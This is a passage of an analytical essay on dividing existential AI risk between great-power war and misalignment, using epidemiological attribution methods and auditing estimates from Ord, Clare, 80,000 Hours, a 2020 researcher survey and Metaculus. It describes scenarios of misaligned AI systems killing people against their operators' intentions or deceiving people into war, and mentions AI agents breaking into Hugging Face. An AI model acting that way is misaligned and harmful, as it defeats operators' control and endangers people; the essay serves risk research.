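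The removal shares of all sources therefore add up to the average number of necessary sources per catastrophe. In the example, 70 catastrophes needed one source and 30 needed two, for an average of 1.3, or 130%. If every catastrophe needed four sources, the shares would add up to 400%. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit, though no single share can exceed 100%.

Removal shares can add up to more than 100%, and overlooking this has affected real disputes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested in an unpublished paper that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause. Subtracting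 misalignment's removal share of 80% from 100% to find war's share would be the same mistake.

There is still some disagreement about whether such sums are acceptable. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* cites Rowe, Powell and Flanders for the view that they are acceptable because several risk factors can contribute to one case. Ord also says that the shares of existential risk factors need not sum to one. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* adds that shares also overlap because some factors act through others. For example, smoking, inactivity and poor diet cause heart disease partly through obesity, cholesterol and blood pressure. War similarly acts through misalignment in cases A and B.

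Researchers who want the shares to sum to exactly 100% can divide the risk among combinations of causes instead of single causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", which give each class of sufficient causes its own percentage. Similarly, the joint category gives the combination of war and misalignment its own percentage.

Shares can also add up to the wrong sum when they are calculated from inconsistent totals. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A common formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, although the two exposures together account for only 44.4% of the disease. The sum is too high even without overlap because each calculation treats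 everyone without its own exposure as having the lowest risk, including the people with the other exposure. Dividing by the true total both times gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. Shares for war and misalignment also need a common total.

### What the removal figures assume

War's 50% removal share depends on comparing the 300 histories with urgency to the 700 without it, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Very fast progress in AI, for instance, could both alarm generals and make systems harder to control. If the misalignment rate in the 300 histories would have been 8% without urgency, instead of 5%, removing war would leave 24 catastrophes among them and 59 in all. War's removal share would then fall to 41%, and the joint category would shrink from 30 to 21.

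Widening the definition of urgency also changes the result. Levine gives an extreme example from medicine: if being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction can be 100%, which doesn't help explain what causes the disease. In the invented example, suppose that 200 of the 700 peaceful histories have some mild military rivalry, and that 16 of the 35 catastrophes occur in those 200. If an analyst counts mild rivalry as urgency, 500 histories remain for comparison, and 19 of them end in catastrophe, a rate of 3.8%. At that rate, there would be 38 catastrophes in all 1,000 histories, so war's removal share rises from 50% to 62% even though the histories are the same.

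Levine's main objection is that a removal figure measures preventable harm only if some intervention could remove the extra risk without changing anything else. She points out that persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect deaths differently from mass liposuction, even if both reduced obesity equally. Similarly, an arms control treaty and a quick victory by one side could both end military urgency, but the victory might leave the winner with more powerful AI systems and nobody able to restrain it. The risk might then not fall to 5%.

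The 80% figure for misalignment assumes that the 80 histories that end in a misalignment catastrophe would all end safely without it, but 45 of them would still have a war or a military race. Among the other 255 histories with urgency, 20 end in deliberate use of AI weapons, a rate of about 7.8%. If the 45 faced the same rate, about 3.5 of them would end that way too. Solving misalignment would then prevent about 76.5 catastrophes instead of 80, and the equal split would change slightly, to about 37 for war and 63 for misalignment.

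The 30 joint catastrophes are a net figure (45 minus 15), so if a wartime chip shortage also prevented some catastrophes, more than 30 of the 45 needed both sources.

Backup causes can hide joint cases in the same way. Pearce and Greenland illustrate this with two people. Either of two exposures is enough to make the first person ill, while the second becomes ill only with both. Each exposure alone therefore causes one illness, and the two together cause two. The totals would be the same if each person were sensitive to a different exposure and nobody needed both. An analyst with only the totals would conclude that there were no joint cases, and could be wrong about one of the two people.

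### How the end date changes the shares

Suppose the example's forecast ran to 2100 instead of 2040, and that by then misaligned systems had caused a catastrophe in 30% of histories without urgency and 33% of histories with it. Urgency would still make a catastrophe more likely, but by a much smaller proportion, because most of the catastrophes it causes early would have happened later anyway.

| Among the 300 histories with urgency | By 2040 | By 2100 |
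|---|---|---|
| Misalignment catastrophes | 45 | 99 |
| Catastrophes expected without urgency | 15 | 90 |
| Excess | 30 | 9 |
| Excess as a share of the catastrophes | 67% | 9% |

Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases from etiologic cases, which people often confuse. An excess case would not have happened by the end of the period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one the exposure helped cause, even if it only made the disease happen sooner. Every excess case is an etiologic case, but the reverse isn't true. The removal rule counts only excess cases, so it can miss catastrophes that military urgency hastened.

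The gap can be large. Greenland and Robins imagine 24 cases of leukaemia over 20 years among soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, when 18 would have been normal. The radiation may have caused 6 cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that 6 cases that would have occurred after the study ended occurred during it. The excess is 6 of 24 either way, but in the second version radiation harmed all 24 people. Even a perfect comparison group would not show which version is true, because the total is the same in both. *Causal models in epidemiology* calls this the most important limitation of the standard formulas.

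The same uncertainty applies to the 99 catastrophes by 2100. Only 9 of them are excess cases, but urgency might have hastened all 99. The 2040 figures narrow the range a little. If urgency never delays a catastrophe, it must have moved 30 into the years before 2040, so it was a cause of at least 30 of the 99. At least 21 of those 30 would have happened by 2100 anyway, so the removal rule for 2100 does not count them in war's share.

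The excess falls to zero for an outcome that is certain to happen eventually. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which killed all its victims once symptoms appeared. All of them would have been dead within 120 years of the infection anyway, so by then rabies had caused no excess deaths. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that the number of people with a backup cause rises as the other causes become more common. If misaligned systems become steadily more dangerous through the century, more of the catastrophes that war hastens will have a backup cause.

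The end date may matter a great deal or hardly at all. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* writes the attributable fraction as a function of age but finds that age usually makes little difference in its examples. In the invented example, the end date makes a very large difference because the catastrophe is so common by 2100 even without urgency.

We can recalculate war's share of the whole risk by assuming that nobody deliberately uses AI weapons to cause a catastrophe after 2040. The total by 2100 is then 329 catastrophes: 210 from misalignment without urgency, 99 from misalignment with urgency, and the 20 deliberate attacks. If there were no urgency, 300 would remain.

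| Rule | War's share by 2040 | War's share by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last link | 20% | 6% |
| First link | 65% | 36% |
| Removal | 50% | 9% |
| Equal split | 35% | 7% |

The removal share falls most steeply, from half the risk to less than a tenth. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how war affects AI development but disagree about whether it is a major source of risk, only because one of their forecasts ends in 2040.

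Counting every hastened catastrophe in full would be a poor solution because it ignores how much sooner each one happened. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death whether the shell would have killed him or he would have lived another 70 years. A count of etiologic cases treats these two possibilities alike, although he loses ten seconds of life in the first and 70 years in the second.

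When timing matters, they suggest measuring it directly, for example in expected years of life lost. Suppose 21 of the hastened catastrophes in the example would otherwise have come 30 years later. Urgency then shortens survival by a total of 630 years across the 300 histories in which it occurs, or 2.1 years per history. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would consider that a serious loss, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term prospects would give more weight to the 9 histories that would otherwise have had no catastrophe by 2100.

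The 30% figure without urgency also has to account for what people would do with the extra time. If developers would learn how to align their systems with three more decades of research, fewer than 30% of the peaceful histories would end in catastrophe by 2100. War's removal share would then be higher, because some of the catastrophes it seemed only to hasten would not have happened without it.

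## Find and correct double counting in published figures

Published estimates of risk from AI and from war almost never include a table of cases, so a reader can't recalculate them under a different rule. But the surrounding text usually shows roughly what the author counted, which is often enough to tell whether adding one estimate to another would count the mixed cases twice or leave them out.

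### How to audit a figure

The audit has five steps.

1. Find the definition. Note which outcome the author means (extinction, a permanent loss of potential or a number of deaths) and what the author counts as risk from AI or from war.
2. Find the period. Two figures need the same end date before anyone adds them or divides one by the other.
3. Work out the rule. Ask where the author would put case A, in which a military race keeps a misaligned system in use, and case B, in which an army rushes one into service. An author who estimates the risk "directly" from war is probably using the last-link rule. One who asks how much safer the world would be without war is using the removal rule.
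4. List what the author left out. The answer is often in a footnote or a reply to a comment.
5. Decide whether to add the figure to another. This is safe only if both cover the same outcome and period, and each mixed case is in exactly one of them.

If two figures overlap by a known amount, the analyst subtracts that amount once from their sum. If the overlap is unknown, the analyst reports a range. Suppose one author gives 10% for misalignment and another gives 2% for war. The total is 12% if no catastrophe is in both figures, and 10% if every catastrophe in the second is also in the first. This range holds only if at least one author counted the cases that involve both misalignment and war. If both left them out, the total could be above 12%.

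### A total that already includes war

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, which includes his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, and he treats great-power war as a risk factor. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says he thinks total risk would fall by about a tenth if such a war were guaranteed not to happen, because countries would cooperate better and build fewer weapons. That reduction is about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points.

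The 1 in 60 is a removal figure, and the 1 in 6 already includes it. Adding the two would give 18.3% instead of 16.7%. It would also be wrong to add the 1 in 60 to the 0.1–1% that Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues for climate change as a risk factor, because removal shares can overlap.

The two figures also limit how much of Ord's AI risk can depend on great-power war. If the entire reduction came from AI risk, that risk would fall from 10% to 8.3%, so at most a sixth of it could depend on war. This limit assumes that peace wouldn't raise any other risk. For example, if peace made a permanent world dictatorship half a percentage point more likely, AI risk could fall by 2.2 points while the total fell by only 1.7. The limit also follows the removal rule, so it excludes catastrophes that war only hastened within the century.

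The overlap could also be zero. Nuclear war can account for very little of the 1.7 points, because Ord puts its total risk at 1 in 1,000. But he puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and halving that risk would account for the full reduction. A neutral guess is that peace would cut every risk by a tenth, in which case AI's part of the reduction is 1 percentage point.

Ord is sceptical of some arguments about combined disasters, because if two unrelated catastrophes each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. This objection is weak against cases A and B, because a war doesn't have to be rare, or a catastrophe in itself, to hurry a deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing a career, includes an estimate of 45% for the chance of a major great-power war by 2100. At that probability, the chance of an AI catastrophe would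 only have to be 12% with a war and 8.3% without one for war to account for the full sixth of Ord's AI figure.

The 1 in 10 probably includes cases A and B. In the interview, Ord multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He makes no exception for a system that a government deployed because of a war.

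However, "unaligned AI" is vague, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* sets out three possible readings of the 1 in 10 figure: it might cover every kind of AI risk, only some kinds because Ord considers the others negligible, or only some kinds while others are substantial but have no estimate. Adding a separate figure for wars fought with obedient AI weapons would be double counting on the first reading but would fill a gap on the third.

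Ord warns that each estimate in his table could easily be three times too high or too low. A commenter on the same post points out that rounding to the nearest power of ten produces about the same error. The AI risk could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the possible overlap with war is small by comparison. Reporting a corrected figure of 8.3% would suggest more precision than the original 10% had.

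Ord's February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, gives no new numbers. He thinks nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, but he sees no clear direction for AI risk. He says racing between AI developers has become worse, but his main example is the contest between Microsoft and Google, which would continue without any threat of war. One of his more hopeful points, that language models are not inherently agents, has since weakened, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If great-power war is now more likely than Ord assumed in 2020, the 1 in 60 should probably rise.

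### Two sets of worlds and an unclear sum

Stephen Clare's 2022 model of great-power conflict puts the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war at 1–2% before 2100. Clare remarks that this lines up well with Ord's 1 in 60, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two figures cover different things. Ord's includes the benefits of better cooperation and fewer weapons, which wouldn't depend on a war starting. Case A depends on international tension, but Clare left its effects out of his model because he was too uncertain about them. Tension could speed up the development of dangerous weapons and make cooperation harder, but he thought it might also encourage states to develop better defences.

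Clare multiplies probabilities along several routes from war to disaster. Nuclear winter, a victor who imposes bad values for ever, and a second disaster after the war all contribute very little. More than 99% of his total comes from new military technologies, for which he gives these ranges:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative military technology | Over 50% | Over 50% |
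| Someone deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| The deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

An auditor needs to know how the total combines the two columns, and Clare's written account doesn't explain it. To test the possibilities, we can take 60% for the first step, Clare's own 35% for the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers, and the midpoint of each remaining range. Worlds with a war then contribute 1.3 percentage points of risk, and worlds without one contribute 0.5.

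| Treatment of the worlds without a war | Total |
|---|---|
| Add their risk | 1.9% |
| Ignore it | 1.3% |
| Subtract the risk that the worlds with a war would have faced in peacetime | 1.1% |

All three totals lie between 1% and 2%, so we can't tell from the published range which method Clare used. Only the third method measures how much risk war adds. If he used the first, more than a quarter of the risk he attributes to great-power war would exist without one. Anyone using his figure as a removal estimate should first check the formulas in the spreadsheet he links to.

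The test is rough because some of the ranges are wide. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the high end, would reduce the first total from 1.9% to about 0.4%. Clare expects some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten as research continues. He also reports that several academics he consulted disliked the model because it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making governments more hostile to each other.

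Clare doesn't separate AI from other new technologies such as biotechnology and directed-energy weapons, and this is the bigger problem for dividing AI risk. He calls AI's share of the risk a key question. The overlap between his figure and an estimate for misalignment could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the whole 1–2%. His figure includes Case B if the command system counts as a new military technology, because he includes deployments that go wrong by accident. It includes Case A only if he added the risk from worlds without a war.

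### Risk "directly" from war

80,000 Hours gives a 0.05–2% chance that war will seriously damage humanity's long-term future. The range is wide partly because the two ends come from different methods.

The low end adds up the risks from five routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war. 80,000 Hours assumes that each contributes about 0.005 percentage points and that they barely overlap, for a total of 0.025%. The high end starts from a curve that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths in wars since 1816. The curve implies that any one war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5% for 50 wars in a century. 80,000 Hours considers this too high and settles on 1%. It then doubles both ends to allow for wars that permanently worsen the future without killing everyone.

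The guide states that its figure covers only catastrophes that come directly from the war. The figure leaves out the possibility that great-power conflict ruins international coordination and so makes it more likely that someone unintentionally deploys a dangerous AI system. That seems to exclude case A. Case B is harder to place, because the army deploys its system in the war and the deaths may look like war deaths.

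At the low end, the overlap with misalignment hardly matters, because it can't be larger than AI's part of the estimate, which is 0.005 percentage points, or 0.01 after the doubling. At the high end, the cases can't be separated, because a curve fitted to past battle deaths contains no information about whether future weapons will stay under their operators' control. The guide also gives the period as "the next century" in one place and "this century" in another, a difference of more than 20 years.

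Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours criticised an earlier estimate of extinction-level war. In an online exchange with Clare, she explained that she had been thinking only of the risk from conflict that remained after setting aside AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, which have their own pages on the organisation's website. An analyst could add a remaining-risk figure of this kind to separate estimates for those three risks without double counting.

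However, the published range for war includes some of the risk already counted under nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours estimates the total extinction-level risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01%, and guesses that half of it comes from escalation in a major conflict. The low-end war estimate of 0.025% includes this half, so adding the nuclear and war estimates gives 0.035% when the correct total is 0.03%. The error here is only 0.005 percentage points, but the same mistake with AI risk could produce an error of a percentage point or more.

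Clare replied to Koehler that the risks would be hard to separate because better relations between the United States and China would reduce all of them. He is right that diplomacy would have this effect, and a leftover figure would badly understate it. This is a reason to calculate a removal share as well, but analysts can still keep the direct risks separate when adding them up.

### Shares from a survey of researchers

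In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers a question much closer to the one an analyst needs. They sent their survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and then give the probability of each of several scenarios:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world.
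- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and eventually fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- A war between humans, made worse by AI, causes the catastrophe.
- People deliberately misuse AI.
- Something else happens.

The war scenario requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI, and that its proximate cause was deliberate human action. It therefore combines a last-link rule with a removal test for AI. Cases A and B do not count as war, because misaligned systems do the killing. A respondent would put them under one of the first three scenarios, though case B might go under "something else" if its command system was too limited to fit any of the three. Case C counts as war, because people give the orders after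 the misaligned system provokes them. Case D is war if AI helped cause the war, and misuse if the war would have happened anyway.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. These medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

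Neither result is a mistake, because medians don't add up the way individual answers do. Suppose three researchers all think misalignment is the main danger but disagree about the form it will take:

| Researcher | Single takeover | Many systems fail | Easily measured goals | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Second | 5% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Third | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
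| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Everyone in this invented group gives misalignment 60%, so the median for the combined category is also 60%. The medians for its three parts add up to only 15%, because each researcher's highest estimate among them is an outlier in its column. The means across all categories add up to 100%.

The survey's means are therefore more useful than its medians for dividing up a total. The means were between 15% and 18% for each named scenario, including war, and 25% for "something else", so they add up to between 100% and 115%. Any excess over 100% probably arises because respondents were told to skip scenarios they had considered for less than an hour, so each mean comes from a slightly different group.

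Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave no more than 10% to at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the survey's unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy were more worried about war and misuse than technical researchers were, at very roughly 15% against 10%. Surveying a different mix of people could therefore change war's share noticeably.

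The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that no AI had influenced, if an aligned AGI could have prevented it. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so more clearly. They also listed as a limitation that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive.

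*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the respondents' median estimate of total AI risk at about 10%. Multiplying this by war's mean share of 15–18% gives 1.5–1.8 percentage points. This is similar to the war figures from Ord and Clare but doesn't confirm them, because the three estimates measure different things. The survey counted deliberate killing in wars that AI helped to cause, Clare also counted accidents with new weapons of every kind, and Ord estimated how far all existential risk would fall without great-power war. Multiplying a median by a mean is also doubtful. The survey is more than six years old and predates both today's AI agents and the Pentagon's push for rapid deployment.

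### Forecasting questions with no heading for war

Forecasting platforms must decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, so their questions should in theory be easier to audit. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update forecasts, has run a series on global catastrophes since 2018. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the person who developed the series, defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, and near extinction as a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. Both definitions are narrower than Ord's because they exclude a population that survives under permanent AI rule.

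The post combines the forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. In September 2023 the results were as follows:

| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | – |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

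The totals given below the table don't match its figures. Assuming the risks are independent, the text gives a total of about 17% for catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction, but the table implies about 12% and 3.7%. The 1.9% can't be right because AI's near-extinction figure alone is 3.39%. The post's author updated the table in September 2023 and probably left the totals from an earlier version.

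The independence assumption is doubtful too, as the post acknowledges, because one catastrophe could make another worse. A commenter adds that the questions aren't mutually exclusive. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity in 2030 and an engineered disease could do the same in 2060. To get shares that add up to 100%, an analyst would have to ask only about the first catastrophe, or count both events and divide by the number of catastrophes.

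Another set of questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks for shares, including the probability that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". In August 2025, 410 forecasters gave this a 28% chance, with a range of 13–54%. By June 2026, 468 forecasters gave it 25%. In the 2023 table, AI accounts for nearly half of the listed catastrophe risk, so the method of combining forecasts may matter as much as what the forecasters believe.

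The shares also come from different groups of people. *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2021) added a question on "other risks", which stood at 20.6% with only 33 forecasters. In an earlier snapshot of the series, the shares for AI, nuclear war, natural pandemics, climate, nanotechnology and other risks added up to 105%, even without engineered pathogens. This doesn't necessarily mean that any forecaster made an error, because each question had its own group of forecasters and nothing required the shares to add up to 100%.

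There is also some reason to doubt the forecasts themselves. One user joked that the best strategy on the question of human extinction by 2100 is always to predict the lowest possible probability, since nobody will be around to score the forecast if extinction happens. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* disagree about how many forecasters take this strategy seriously. Someone who cares even slightly about accuracy has little reason to follow it, because points awarded in 2100 are worth almost nothing today.

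The mixed case is hard to classify mainly because of the question's wording. "Due to" could refer to the final cause or to anything without which the catastrophe wouldn't have happened, and a "failure-mode" could include a mistake as well as misalignment. The series has a heading for nuclear war but none for war in general, so a war fought with obedient autonomous weapons would have to go under other risks, or under AI if someone read the question loosely. The series therefore can't show how AI risk divides between war and misalignment.

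The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament doesn't supply that division either. According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and 169 people developed and discussed forecasts in four stages. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 89 were experts. The headline questions were about extinction and catastrophe because these were easier to define precisely than existential risk. The difference between one of the tournament's AI figures and Ord's 10% would therefore reflect different definitions as well as different opinions.

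The institute has had trouble closing this gap. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg writes that the institute first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's, but after interviews with experts it couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A question that a judge can settle may have to leave out some of the outcomes that worry people most.

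No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2020 attempt to divide AI risk by source.

### Adding figures from different authors

The table applies the last step of the audit for a reader who already has an estimate for misalignment and wants to know whether to add a figure for war.

| Figure for war | Cases A and B | Add it to an estimate for misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 60 | Included if peace between great powers would have prevented them | No, since the figure is part of risks he has already counted |
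| Clare, 1–2% | B included, A uncertain | Not until someone separates AI from other technologies |
| 80,000 Hours, 0.05–2% | A apparently excluded, B uncertain | Yes at the low end, but the high end may overlap |
| 2020 survey, mean of 15–18% of AI risk | Excluded | Yes, if the other estimate comes from the same survey |
| Metaculus, no general figure for war | Uncertain | There is nothing to add |

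Adding a war figure to Ord's 10% for unaligned AI can make the total too high or too low. Clare's upper figure brings the total to 12%, which probably counts some wartime failures of AI weapons twice. The upper figure from 80,000 Hours also brings it to 12%, but if Ord meant to leave out systems that governments deployed under military pressure, neither he nor 80,000 Hours has counted case A, and the true total is higher. An analyst who doesn't know which reading of Ord is correct should report both possibilities.

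None of these sources gives shares that an analyst could use under every rule. The 2020 survey comes closest, attributing 15–18% of AI risk to war under something like the last-link rule. An analyst can't convert this figure into a removal share or an equal split, because the survey didn't collect estimates of how many of the misalignment catastrophes would have happened without a war or a military race.

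## Collect new estimates that count each case once

Unlike the 2020 survey, a new one could collect estimates of how many misalignment catastrophes would have happened without a war or a military race. Respondents would first give the chance of military urgency, then the chance of each direct cause with and without it. They wouldn't have to decide whether case A belongs to war or to misalignment, because the analyst could apply any rule to their answers afterwards.

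### Six questions for two causes

Respondents need two definitions. An AI catastrophe is the first event before 2041 that kills at least 100 million people within a year and would not have done so without AI. Military urgency occurs when a government or company cuts short a required test or overrides a written safety warning, then deploys a powerful AI system or keeps one in use, and gives a war or a foreign military rival as a main reason. A system is powerful if it can direct weapons, or if it can do AI research as well as the leading human researchers.

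| | Question | Answer in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the chance that military urgency occurs before 2041 and before any AI catastrophe? | 30% |
| 2 | If it occurs, what is the chance that a misaligned system directly causes an AI catastrophe before 2041? | 15% |
| 3 | If it doesn't occur, what is the chance that a misaligned system directly causes one? | 5% |
| 4 | If it occurs, what is the chance that people directly cause an AI catastrophe by fighting a war? | 6.7% |
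| 5 | If it doesn't occur, what is the chance that people directly cause one in this way? | 0% |
| 6 | If it occurs and a misaligned system then causes an AI catastrophe, what is the chance that there would have been no AI catastrophe before 2041 without the urgency? | 67% |

These answers reproduce the example with 1,000 histories. Multiplying 30% by 15% gives 4.5%, or 45 histories in which a misaligned system causes a catastrophe after military urgency. Two-thirds of those, or 30, go into the joint category.

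Like the example, the six questions leave out case C. To include it, a survey could ask how likely it is that a misaligned system provoked the war and that the war would not have happened otherwise. The two direct causes also leave out some AI risks, such as a terrorist attack or a fatal mistake. Each further direct cause needs its own pair of questions, one with urgency and one without.

The word "powerful" keeps the first question from having an obvious answer. Without it, the answer might already be yes, because Hegseth's memo of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements, and some office may already have skipped a test for a minor system and given a foreign rival as the reason. If nearly every history contains urgency, respondents have almost no peaceful ones to compare. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how forecasters at the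 Forecasting Research Institute handled a similar problem when they wrote questions about AI risk. They adjusted thresholds when a "yes" or a "no" looked too close to certain.

### A clause that settles the four test cases

Whoever judges the outcome needs instructions for sorting it. A clause like this one would work:

> What was the direct cause of the first AI catastrophe? The answer is "misaligned system" if most of the deaths came from actions that an AI system took against its operators' intentions. The answer is "war" if most came from attacks that people ordered, even if an AI system deceived or provoked them into giving the order. A weapon that carries out its orders is part of the attack. The answer is "other" in all remaining cases. The answers to two more questions don't change the direct cause. Was the misaligned system, or an earlier system that helped design it, put into service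 or kept there because of military urgency? Did a misaligned system provoke the war?

| Case | Direct cause | Military urgency? | Did a misaligned system provoke the war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misaligned system | Yes | No |
| B | Misaligned system | Yes | No |
| C | War | Depends on why the system was in service | Yes |
| D | War | No misaligned system | No |

Case A is the reason for mentioning earlier systems, since the committee voted to keep Agent-4 but its successor Consensus-1 did the killing.

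A looser definition can be fine for estimating total AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues count human extinction as "due to AI" if AI is its direct or proximate cause, and they also include events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. This combines the last-link rule with a removal test. The definition can't separate war from misalignment because, at a large enough scale, cases A and B would qualify, and so would C and D if AI's part in them was essential and recent.

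No judge could settle the sixth question, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the urgency. It therefore belongs in a survey rather than a tournament that scores forecasters.

### How a list changes the answers

A simpler survey would list several sources of risk and ask for a percentage beside each, but people's answers depend heavily on the list.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, demonstrated the problem with cars that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by starting failure and to estimate how many each branch had caused. One group saw six branches plus "all other problems". Two more groups saw only three of the six, again with "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give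 the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Three branches missing (29 people) | The other three missing (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
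| "All other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The 29 people in the middle column should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see, even though their instructions stated that the list was probably incomplete. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failure was less likely overall.

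Experts did only a little better. Sixteen mechanics, from a group averaging about 15 years' experience, put 21.5% under "all other problems". Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, they should have put 44.1% there. They moved about two-fifths of the removed branches' share into that category, while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about a sixth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches.

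The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of *H* over its alternative *A* is

*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*))

where *s* is support. Unpacking a description into its parts usually adds support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more vivid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment has a support of 6 and "other causes" a support of 2. Misalignment then gets 75%. If "war, misuse, mistakes and other causes" has a support of 4, misalignment falls to 60%, although the respondent has learned nothing new.

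One objection is that respondents reasonably treat a detailed list as a hint about what matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples with a particular number of children. The last digit of each person's phone number determined which number they were asked about. This choice was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

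Craig Fox and Robert Clemen describe another mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, and they found that the final answers stay too close to an even split. A simple version of this idea is

stated share = *w*/*K* + (1 − *w*)*b*

where *K* is the number of lines, *b* is what the person really believes and *w* is the weight on the even split. Suppose someone believes that misalignment accounts for 60% of AI risk, war for 10% and everything else for 30%, and that *w* is 0.3. Their answers would depend on the list as follows:

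| List | Misalignment | War | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely misalignment scenarios, war, everything else | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Misalignment, war, everything else | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| Misalignment, two equally likely kinds of war, everything else | 49.5% | 22% | 28.5% |

War's share rises from 13% to 22% without any new evidence about war.

The 2020 survey had six lines, three of them for misalignment. An even split across the lines would give war 16.7%, close to the survey's mean for war, and misalignment 50%, close to its median for misalignment. The match doesn't show that respondents divided the risk evenly, because their individual answers varied widely. But an organiser would need to give a second group a different list to find out how much the list affected the result.

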